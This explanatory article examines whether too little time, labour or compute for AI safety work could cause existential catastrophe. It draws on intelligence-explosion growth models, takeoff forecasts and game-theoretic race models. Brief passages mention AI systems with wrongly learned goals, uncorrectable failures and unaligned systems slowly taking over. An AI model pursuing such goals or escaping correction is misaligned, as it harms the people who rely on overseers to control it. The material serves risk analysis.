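# Too Little Time or Money for AI Safety as an Existential Risk

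## The claim, where it comes from and the terms it uses

Some researchers believe that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe because the safety work that would have prevented it got too little time or too few resources. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, for example under a dictatorship that nobody can remove. Safety work is research, testing and security meant to keep AI systems from causing catastrophe. Proponents usually explain the shortage in one of two ways. AI progress may suddenly accelerate, so that dangerous systems exist before anyone has learned to control them. Or developers and states may race one another and spend on speed what they would otherwise have spent on safety.

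### Wei Dai's list

The claim comes from Wei Dai and Daniel Kokotajlo's list *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* (2019). Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, compiled it in a couple of hours and posted it on the forum LessWrong. Kokotajlo, who now leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, later offered to keep it up to date. Dai wanted the list to be complete enough that avoiding everything on it would remove most of the existential risk from AI. The first item is "Insufficient time/resources for AI safety", with an intelligence explosion and an AI race as example causes. The second is insufficient global coordination, "leading to the above". Many of the later items are more direct failures, such as goals that developers specify badly or that a system learns wrongly, coding errors, and values that drift as AI systems modify themselves.

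Dai warned that the items overlap, since some of them are causes or subcategories of others. The item at the top, a shortage of time or money for safety work, does no enormous damage directly, but it makes other failures more likely to go uncorrected. For example, an AI system with wrongly learned goals can do enormous damage, and an understaffed research team may leave those goals in place because nobody ran the test that would have revealed them, or because somebody ran it and there was no time to retrain the system. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, classifies war in a similar way. Conflict is a "risk factor" when it weakens humanity's ability to deal with other dangers, and a source of existential risk only when it directly causes the catastrophe. On that scheme a shortage of safety work is a risk factor, so adding "risk from lack of time" to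 "risk from misaligned AI" as if they were separate dangers would be double counting. The shortage matters only to the extent that more work would have caught the failure, so it makes little difference if making AI safe turns out to be very easy or impossible.

Neglect alone can also cause a shortage, without any race or acceleration. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers into malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs, and puts failure to invest in safety research under organizational risks.

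### Terms

Alignment is the part of safety work concerned with getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) uses a wider definition, under which a system is aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Under the narrower definition, an aligned system can still do terrible things if its owner wants it to, so safety work includes more than alignment. Capability research aims to make AI systems more capable rather than safer.

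An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress that occurs when AI systems do the research that improves AI. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. Forecasters have tried to define when such an explosion would begin and end. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach a series of milestones, including the Automated Coder, a system that fully automates coding. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, the takeoff period begins at a similar milestone, when AI automates AI engineering, and ends when AI surpasses the best human experts in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, a scenario figure rather than an estimate, which Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

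An AI race is competition in which developers or states gain by reaching more capable AI before their rivals. A developer's or country's lead is how many months of progress it is ahead of its nearest rival. Besides the gain from winning, racing developers have another reason to be careless. A catastrophe would harm everyone, so a developer that speeds up bears only part of the danger it adds. The part it ignores because others bear it is the hazard externality. In Gan's model with three equal developers, each counts a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and none counts losses to people outside the industry.

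Pacing means deliberately developing frontier AI below maximum speed, but not necessarily halting it. The think tank IFP proposes a conditional version in which policymakers first specify which kinds of automated AI research would be dangerous. Developers who cross a threshold would then face incentives to move resources into applications of existing AI or into making automated research safer.

### Time, labour and compute

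"Time or resources" covers three things, any of which can run short on its own. Calendar time is the time left before a dangerous system exists. Research labour is the supply of people, and increasingly of AI agents, who can do safety research well. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI.

Compute is the easiest of the three to quantify because its uses compete directly. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes a developer that devotes 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety research. The 5 percent is the developer's safety share, a term that can also refer to money or staff. Any increase in that share has to come from customers or from capability research. Taking compute from capability research also slows the frontier, which gives safety researchers some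 extra calendar time, whereas taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged.

A larger budget can pay for chips and researchers, though good researchers take years to train. It adds calendar time only if it slows AI development. Otherwise, how much the money helps depends on how far extra researchers and chips can make up for a shortage of time.

### Work that has to happen in sequence

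That substitution has a limit, which the economist Phil Trammell explains by comparing research with manufacturing in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Doubling every input to a factory at least doubles its output, because the second set of machines can do whatever the first set does. A research team that doubles in size may find the same result twice, which is worth no more than finding it once. He argues that extra researchers help only as far as they can divide a problem into different useful tasks, work on them simultaneously and recombine the results. Some experiments consist of computations that must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments to run side by side but don't shorten any of them. Members of large teams also have to avoid duplicating work and learn from each other's results, and this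 applies to a million AI researchers as much as to people.

*A note about differential technological development*, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on alignment, gives an invented example of what this could mean for safety. Suppose that aligning a human-level AI takes 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that many people can work on at once. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If human-level AI is 26 years away, a project that finishes all 900 person-years of divisible work but brings the AI two years closer makes things worse, because it leaves 24 years for work that needs 25.

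Almost all research has some sequential part, so the example alone doesn't show that safety will lose out. It will only if safety work is harder to divide than capability research, or further from completion. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that safety work is harder to divide. He expected safe AI to depend on mathematics and on insights that build on one another, but thought people could assemble unsafe AI from many separate pieces and a lot of computing power. He tentatively concluded that slower economic growth would be good news.

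This is only an informed intuition, and people who know the field disagree with it. A commenter on Soares's note pointed out that his examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering can be divided well among many people, as the speed of technological progress in wartime shows. The reply was that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that large numbers of engineers become useful only once somebody has worked out the framework. Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, appears to reject the idea that safety work is harder to divide than AI research, according to a discussion titled *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?* In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, the economist Hanson held that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, since people would know more later.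 Waiting works if the warning comes early and money can then buy progress quickly, but Yudkowsky and Soares deny that money can do this. Trammell notes that hardly anyone has studied how well research can be divided, even for AI research in general.

### How a shortage could come about

Acceleration starts when AI systems can do most of the engineering in AI research. A developer runs many copies of such a system, and the copies find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more or better AI researchers. Gains that used to take years then take months. During the takeoff period in Gan's calibration, AI covers the first half of the capability scale in about 15 months and the second half in about 3. Safety work speeds up less, perhaps because more of it is sequential or because people have to check results from AI they can't yet trust. The developer then has a system whose failures nobody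 can correct, while the safety problems remain unsolved. The same lack of time affects laws and institutions. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the world would have no time for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error".

The doubtful step in the argument is that AI would speed up safety research less than capability research. If AI sped up both by the same factor, there would be less time, but the amount of safety work done per step of capability would stay the same.

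Competition can reduce safety work even if AI progress doesn't accelerate. Suppose that the first developer to arrive gets most of the customers, or a military advantage. A developer can then improve its chance of winning by moving chips and staff from safety to capability research, so its rivals do the same. If they all move the same amount, nobody's position has improved and everyone is less safe, an outcome that Hendrycks and colleagues describe as "in no one's best interest". A developer that holds back alone mostly helps its rivals win. By September 2026, AI executives and researchers increasingly saw a race that they couldn't safely slow on their own, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools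 for slowing down (Nolan, 2026).

Each process makes the other worse. Competing developers automate research as soon as they can, which brings the acceleration forward. Once progress is fast, a lead of a few months means a large gap in capability, so the lead matters more and developers are under more pressure to protect it. The lead also limits how long a developer can pause, since one that is three months ahead can stop for about three months before a rival at full speed catches up. A developer without rivals could respond to an acceleration by slowing down, and if progress stayed gradual, governments would have years to agree on rules even during a race.

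Gradual AI progress isn't automatically safe. In *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, Dai worries that alignment adds costs to both the design and the use of AI systems. If the first human-level systems to spread through the economy are unaligned, aligned ones may never catch up, even if the unaligned systems take over slowly.

### A toy calculation

The numbers here are invented and only show how the quantities relate. If making advanced AI safe takes 10 units of work, researchers complete 1 unit a year, and 1.5 years remain, they will finish 1.5 units and fall 8.5 units short.

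If the budget doubles and returns follow a square root, meaning that four times the resources give twice the speed, researchers work about 1.4 times as fast and finish about 2.1 units. To close the gap without more time, they would have to work about 6.7 times as fast, which would need a budget about 44 times as large. Gan assumes that half of the learning in safety research happens without any dedicated compute and that the other half has square-root returns, so doubling the safety share would raise the total to only about 1.8 units. If 2 of the 10 units had to be done one after the other and took a year each, no budget would be large enough to close the gap.

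AI help changes the answer more than money does. If AI made safety work 10 times as fast for the last six months, researchers would finish 6 of the 10 units, 1 in the first year and 5 in those six months. To finish all 10, the work would have to go 18 times as fast over the same six months.

The toy model treats safety as a job that is either finished or not, which is disputed. In Gan's model, safety knowledge lowers the danger gradually, so unfinished work still protects people. But Dai (2025), in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, suggests that short pauses may be worth surprisingly little compared with long ones, because AI can go wrong in many separate ways and fixing a few of them may leave the outcome unchanged.

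The toy model also holds the deadline fixed, but safety work itself might move it. Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argues that company leaders hold back a system while they can see that it has unsolved problems, so solving the visible problems brings release forward and leaves less time for the obscure ones. One commenter doubted that leaders would hold back, arguing that unsolved alignment problems are already visible and nobody in charge has acted to halt development.

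### What has to be true

For a shortage of time or resources to be a main cause of catastrophe, several things have to hold at once, and the evidence for them is of very different kinds:

- A lot of necessary safety work will still be undone when dangerous systems become possible.
- Capability will advance quickly enough, or start from close enough, that the remaining time is short compared with that work.
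- AI will not speed up safety work as much as it speeds up capability research. If it does, a short takeoff period may contain plenty of safety work.
- Where the explanation is a race, competition actually changes what developers do. A developer that thinks the risk is small would spend little on safety even with no rival in sight.
- More time, staff or compute would go into useful safety work, and those in charge would act on the results.

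## Growth models of how little time an intelligence explosion could leave

I. J. Good set out the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

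Good did not say how long each design would take. If the first machine takes a year to design its successor and each later design takes half as long as the one before, the whole series is over within two years. If each design is so much harder than the last that it takes twice as long, people have more time to study each new machine before the next arrives. Both series fit his premises, but the first leaves far less time for safety work.

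### When progress accelerates

Economists and forecasters now usually model software efficiency instead of generations of machines. When software efficiency doubles, a developer can get the same performance from half the compute, or run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research input to date doubles.

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, so progress slows if the human workforce is fixed. If AI does all the research, the workforce also doubles with each doubling of efficiency, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, because this ratio is then below 1. When r is below 1, the research needed grows faster than the workforce, and progress slows.

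Suppose that the first doubling takes six months (an invented figure) and that the number of chips never changes. The doublings then take this many months:

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 2 | r = 1.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Third | 3.0 | 4.8 | 8.5 |
| Fourth | 2.1 | 4.2 | 10.1 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 3.8 | 12.0 |
| Tenth | 0.3 | 2.1 | 28.5 |
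| All ten together | 20 | 38 | 148 |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about 1,000. With r at 2, the ten doublings take 20 months, and the last five take only three months. With r at 0.8, all ten take more than 12 years. With r at 2, the model reaches infinite efficiency after about 20.5 months, which is physically impossible, so modellers add a ceiling.

The starting speed matters as well as r. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, all ten doublings would take about 25 months even at r = 0.8. So an r below 1 doesn't guarantee safety researchers plenty of time.

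The calculation also assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much useful research, which Trammell doubts because large teams duplicate work. Growth models account for this with a parameter, λ. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make research go only twice as fast. r is then the returns to useful research multiplied by λ, so returns of 1.5 would give an r of 0.75, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

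Until AI can do all the research, the tasks left to people may limit its pace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, so doing more of one is a poor replacement for the others. Efficiency gains allow more AI research per chip, while capability gains shrink the share of tasks that only humans can do. If a developer made only efficiency gains, it would have more and more AI researchers waiting for the same few people to do the remaining tasks.

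### Forethought's estimates

Researchers at Forethought applied this condition to AI in two papers in 2025. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether automating AI research would cause a software intelligence explosion, meaning one driven by better algorithms and data without any extra chips. Davidson and Tom Houlden then estimated its size in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

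Davidson and Houlden's model has three main inputs. The first is how much software progress speeds up once AI can fully automate the research. They used a range of 2 to 32 times, with 8 in the middle. The second is r, which they put between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The third is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which they guessed was between 6 and 16 factors of ten.

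They ran the model many times with different values from these ranges. Their overall guess was that the explosion had about a 60 percent chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of fitting more than ten years of progress into that time. A year of progress here means what AI has recently gained in a year from software and compute together.

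These percentages depend heavily on the input ranges. About 58 percent of the range for r lies above 1 on a logarithmic scale, so it is unsurprising that acceleration came out somewhat more likely than not. Davidson estimated the limits of software by interviewing people about possible improvements and asking them to guess how large the gains would be. When a commenter objected that the range was too narrow, he agreed that the criticism was fair and that a wider range would put more probability on really dramatic explosions.

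The range for r is based on more data. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes earlier estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, all giving a substantial probability that r is above 1. It concludes that the evidence for accelerating returns is suggestive but highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the models probably have the wrong form.

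One reason for doubt is that software and compute grew together during the years these data cover. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains at high levels of training compute but fairly small ones at low levels. Some of the progress credited to research may therefore have come from added compute. If so, r would be lower in an explosion with a fixed number of chips. It is also unclear whose labour to count. A narrow definition of the field leaves out people in neighbouring fields who contributed, while a broad one includes people who didn't.

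### Experiments need compute

The most important objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI research depends on experiments, which need compute. A developer that automates its research might go from a thousand researchers to the equivalent of a million, but it would still have the same data centres the next day. Most of the new researchers would have to wait to run experiments, because chips would be limited and some would be needed to run the researchers themselves. Software would then improve only as fast as the experiments allowed, even if the AI researchers were brilliant.

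How severe this is depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ percent more compute per researcher. With σ at 0, research needs compute and labour in fixed proportions, so more of one is useless without more of the other. With a high σ, either can largely replace the other.

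Suppose that compute and labour start out equally important, and that labour then rises a thousandfold while compute stays the same. Research output doesn't increase if σ is 0, roughly doubles if σ is 0.5, rises about 32-fold if σ is 1, and rises about 266-fold if σ is 2. Whenever σ is below 1, output has an upper limit with compute fixed, however much labour is added.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first empirical estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, for frontier AI research. They fitted two versions of a model to data on compute and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In the baseline version, which counts raw compute, compute and labour were strong substitutes, so AI could plausibly accelerate its own improvement without many more chips. In the second version, which accounts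 for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ was about 0, so AI labour alone might do little to accelerate progress.

The two versions measure compute in different units. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, ten times as much compute lets them run ten times as many. If they have to test ideas at the scale of the newest models, and those models have also grown tenfold, they can run no more experiments than before. The transformer suggests that scale sometimes matters a lot, because a small test would have made it look less useful than it was. But it would be surprising if every useful idea were like that. Whitfill and Wu warn that their measures of research compute and wages are limited, so their data don't settle which version is more accurate.

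A million AI researchers would also have strong reasons to look for ways around the compute shortage. They could get better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, use less compute for each experiment, or move to kinds of research that need less of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists these options, along with algorithmic progress that needs no experiments. Nobody knows whether they would be enough, since nobody has yet had so much research labour with so little compute relative to it.

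A compute bottleneck might also loosen over time. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, designs better chips, or automates the factories that make them. The two chip loops take longer than the software loop because the chips have to be manufactured. If σ is low, the likely result is a slower acceleration that depends on the supply of chips, which governments could see and perhaps control.

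### Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that growth in machine intelligence is unlikely to keep accelerating for long. He thinks claims of sustained acceleration need very strong evidence, because such growth rarely lasts. Good ideas usually get harder to find. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip, for example, took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Bottlenecks and physical limits also tend to stop growth that looks explosive at first. He adds that intelligence hasn't grown in proportion to the resources behind it. Chess programs gained rating points at a roughly steady rate while their computing power grew exponentially.

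The r condition already allows for ideas getting harder to find, which rules out an explosion only if the difficulty grows faster than the AI workforce. The chip figures are also weaker evidence against an explosion than they look. Over those four decades, density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times, which is about five doublings of output for each doubling of input. If denser chips had increased the number of researchers in proportion, progress would have sped up.

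His point about chess is harder to answer. Transistor density doesn't measure intelligence, and doubling the number of copies of an AI researcher doesn't make the researcher twice as good. Forethought's condition requires that extra copies produce extra research, which again raises the questions about duplicated work and experiments. The answer might also depend on how ability is measured. A small gain in chess rating can decide most games, and a small gain in a researcher's judgment might prevent many wasted experiments.

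Thorstad's case is strongest against growth without a foreseeable end, but safety work could run out of time with much less growth than that. In the table above, ten doublings with r at 2 take 20 months, which would leave little time for safety work even if progress then stopped. To rule this out, Thorstad would have to show that progress stalls before AI becomes dangerous, and general facts about growth don't show where that point is.

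### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model takes a different approach. It includes coding, research judgment and the compute for experiments, and simulates how they affect one another. AI Futures Project published it in December 2025. The milestones that follow the Automated Coder include:

- Superhuman AI Researcher: AI can do all of the research as well, and is as good at choosing and interpreting experiments as the best human researcher.
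- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Artificial Superintelligence: AI is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional.

The takeoff period ends at Top-Expert-Dominating AI, but many of the group's published figures run to superintelligence, so they include some additional time.

In the first stage of the model, AI gets better at coding until it can do all of it. This makes experiments quicker to set up, but it helps less and less as compute for experiments runs short. In the second stage, AI develops what the group calls research taste, the ability to pick good directions and learn a lot from each experiment. Better taste gets more progress out of the same chips, so it can partly make up for the shortage of compute. In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves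 itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

Whether the third stage accelerates depends mainly on how fast AI's taste improves and how fast new ideas get harder to find. The group tests this by holding coding and compute fixed and asking whether better taste alone would make each doubling of AI's research speed-up take less time than the last. With modeller Eli Lifland's median settings, each doubling took 20 percent longer than the one before, much like the r = 0.8 column in the table. But in 38 percent of simulations the doublings got faster. In the group's earlier model, built for its scenario AI 2027, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, close to the r = 2 column.

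Progress in the full model is faster than in this test because compute keeps growing. Lifland's settings gave a 26 percent chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than one year and a 43 percent chance of doing so in less than three. He raised these to 30 and 60 percent, mostly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy.

The forecasts have changed a lot since then, mostly in their dates. The December model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had. About two years of that delay came from modeling a smaller AI speedup to research before coding is fully automated, partly because the older model had ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug. About another year came from including the compute needed for experiments. By April 2026 the forecasts had moved earlier again. In AI Futures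 Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI was doing longer coding tasks sooner than they had expected.

*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, criticized the AI Futures Model for its complexity. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, while METR's alternative has 8. One of the 33 parameters concerns AI systems' time horizon, which METR measures as the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks take a person. The parameter determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier to achieve than the last, and changing it could move the forecast for Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

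In August 2026 AI Futures Project gave most weight to another measure, coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up a developer's programmers. Predictions of the date of Automated Coder based on uplift, revenue and time horizon were similar, which the group found somewhat encouraging. It also began accounting for the time developers need to train a new model before they can use many of their software improvements, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, another of the modellers, went further and gave a 25 percent chance that unknown sequential steps would make the takeoff last at least six months.

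Less than three months later, the group concluded that the model had forecast progress that was too slow. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) worked out that AI alone had sped up Anthropic's progress 1.7 times. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the forecasters now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

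Lifland and colleagues reached these dates partly by keeping only the simulations that matched the new estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The first method relies on simulations that were very unlikely under the model. If the model was wrong about the present for a reason that also affects the future, selecting those simulations won't correct the forecast. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but came to no strong conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors.

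These forecasts cover both when an explosion might begin and how long it would last, and both matter for safety work. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in early 2027 and Top-Expert-Dominating AI before the end of that year, there would be less than 12 months between them. A later start would leave more years for preparation, even if the explosion were just as short. But Kokotajlo suspects a later takeoff could be extremely fast, because developers would have accumulated vast amounts of compute by then.

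### Why present data can't fix the numbers

The models are useful for identifying which quantities matter. They suggest that it matters a lot whether AI gets better at choosing experiments, whether small experiments can replace large ones, and how quickly ideas become harder to find. It matters less whether AI can write the last few percent of a developer's code if there aren't enough chips to run the code right away.

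Growth models can't determine what their parameters will be once AI does all the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* says that economists have mostly checked this kind of model against economies and industries that grow by a few percent a year, much more slowly than an intelligence explosion would. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he didn't trust the AI Futures Model that much about dates, and trusted it even less about takeoff speeds. He also expected arguments about how to model takeoff to matter more over the following year than new evidence about the parameters.

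The speed-up of 1.7 shows why, because it fits both a low and a high σ. In the earlier example with equal amounts of compute and labour, it fits a σ of 0.5 if AI has multiplied the useful labour by about 5.7. Research speed would then be close to its limit, since at that σ extra labour can never make research more than twice as fast. The same speed-up fits a σ of 2 if AI has multiplied the labour by about 2.6, and extra labour could then keep speeding up research without limit.

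Telling them apart would require a good measure of how much labour AI adds, but estimates of coding uplift this year have ranged from 1.04 to 4 times. Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials to measure σ directly. A developer could run one by giving some teams more AI help and others more compute, then comparing their progress. The result would apply only to today's mixture of people and AI, but it would show how soon extra labour stops helping when compute is fixed.

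## Models of competition and why rivals would choose less safety than they want

Growth models describe how fast AI research could go, but developers decide how fast to go and what to give up for speed. Game theory studies decisions like these, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do. Its models can show which assumptions are enough to make well-informed developers take risks that all of them would rather avoid, though they can't measure how dangerous a real AI race is.

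### Racing to the precipice

Much of the later work builds on a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

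A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1, both know this, and enmity is 1. The weaker team has nothing to lose by dropping all its precautions, which would give it a score of 1.1. To stay ahead, the stronger team can set its safety no higher than 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If enmity is only 0.5, the stronger team can raise its safety to 0.8, which gives it a score of 0.7. The weaker team could match that score only by cutting its own safety to 0.4. It has no reason to do so, because it values its rival's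 success half as much as its own, and a 40 percent chance of succeeding itself is therefore worth no more to it than an 80 percent chance that its rival succeeds. The chance of disaster falls to 20 percent.

The teams' safety choices also depend on what they know. If the same two teams, with enmity at 1 and µ at 2, each know only their own capability, then in equilibrium each sets its safety at half its capability. The stronger team therefore wins with a safety of 0.75 and a 25 percent chance of disaster. If neither team knew even its own capability, both would choose complete safety.

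Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, the formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the top right case, both teams would have been glad to make a binding commitment to safety in advance. Before learning its capabilities, each team could expect a payoff of 0.5 if both took every precaution, but only about 0.29 in equilibrium.

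Adding teams raises the danger because a team benefits from its own precautions only if it wins. With five evenly matched teams, each wins one time in five, so safety is worth less to it, but cutting safety still raises its chance of winning by the same amount. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners does. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. At µ = 10 and enmity 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five.

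Enmity encourages developers to take risks because it makes losing to a rival worse. A developer that considers a rival's safe AI nearly as good as its own has little reason to gamble on safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) suggests that firms might see it that way because being first may not be much of an advantage, or because a disaster may threaten the wider economy they depend on.

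The finding about knowledge is the most surprising and the least robust. It depends on the rule that the highest score always wins, so a team with a rival just behind it knows that a tiny cut in safety could decide the race. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model two states racing for a military technology, where a better score only raises the chance of winning, by an amount they call decisiveness. When the states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart and cut safety drastically if they are nearly level. The reduction in competition is the larger effect unless the race is highly decisive, so it is usually safer for capabilities to be public than for each state to know only its own. Even Armstrong and colleagues' original formulas give the same result when enmity and µ are both low.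 With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67 percent if capabilities are public and 78 percent if they are private.

### When cutting corners spreads

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety once and works out the best choice exactly. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models a population of developers that copy whichever strategies are doing well. Two developers at a time run a race of W rounds. In each round a developer plays SAFE, which costs something and moves it forward at speed 1, or UNSAFE, which is free and moves it forward at a higher speed s. Each round brings in some income, and whoever finishes first gets a large prize. A developer that always plays UNSAFE has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its earnings. Others may also catch it cutting corners, and it then earns nothing that round.

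In a short race the prize matters far more than the income along the way. Suppose that cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and that the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Ignoring the small sums earned in each round, one developer's average payoff per round, as a fraction of the prize divided by W, is:

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Developer plays SAFE | 0.5 | 0 |
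| Developer plays UNSAFE | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The two developers face a prisoner's dilemma, because each gets a higher payoff from UNSAFE whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both played SAFE. At a 70 percent chance of disaster, the payoff for playing UNSAFE against a safe rival drops to 0.45, so neither of two safe developers would gain by switching. But a safe developer still gets nothing against an unsafe one, and UNSAFE spreads anyway.

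In general, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when p is above 1 − 1/s, but safe play only spreads when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). At a speed of 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Unsafe play takes over between the two thresholds even though it makes everyone worse off, so enforcing safety would help there. This range widens with more than two developers, because it is more likely that at least one of them is unsafe and wins. Developers that start out safe and then copy their rival's last move don't change the thresholds in a short race, because the unsafe developer is already ahead by the time they respond.

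Long races usually favour safety. When the prize is far off, the income from each round matters most, and a developer that has a disaster or is caught playing unsafely loses that income. Unsafe play then spreads only if the risks of disaster and of getting caught are both small. Han and colleagues found that the dilemma can even reverse, so that developers play safe when they would all earn more by taking risks.

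They conclude that forcing safety can lower welfare. In short races with a speed of 1.5, this happens when p is below 33 percent. This conclusion doesn't carry over to existential catastrophe. In the payoffs, arriving 1.5 times as fast is 1.5 times as good, and a disaster costs the developer its earnings. In an extension, the other racers share the loss, but people outside the race still don't count. Someone who did count them would not accept a one-in-three risk of extinction to get the same technology somewhat sooner. In the long race, the case for taking risks also depends on precautions being expensive. In the published settings, they cost half of a safe developer's share of each round's income.

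*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a laboratory version of the race game and found that players who were behind were more inclined to choose UNSAFE.

### Cheaper safety and cheaper compute

Reducing how much safety slows developers down may lower risk less than one would hope. Robert Trager and four colleagues show why in a model that the group Modeling Cooperation turned into a web app. In the model, a developer chooses among combinations of safety and performance. A better safety technique makes its present system safer, but also lets it build a more capable system at a risk it was already willing to accept. Suppose a developer tolerates a 10 percent risk and a breakthrough cuts the risk of its current design to 5 percent. If it responds by building a stronger system with an 8 percent risk, the breakthrough has reduced the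 risk by two percentage points instead of five.

This is called risk compensation, and the standard example is drivers who go faster because they wear seatbelts. Seatbelts still save lives because faster driving usually offsets only part of the safety gain, but competition can push AI developers to offset all of it. In rare versions of the model, risk ends up higher than before the breakthrough, though Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. Dai worries about the same kind of effect, in which solving the visible safety problems leads to earlier release.

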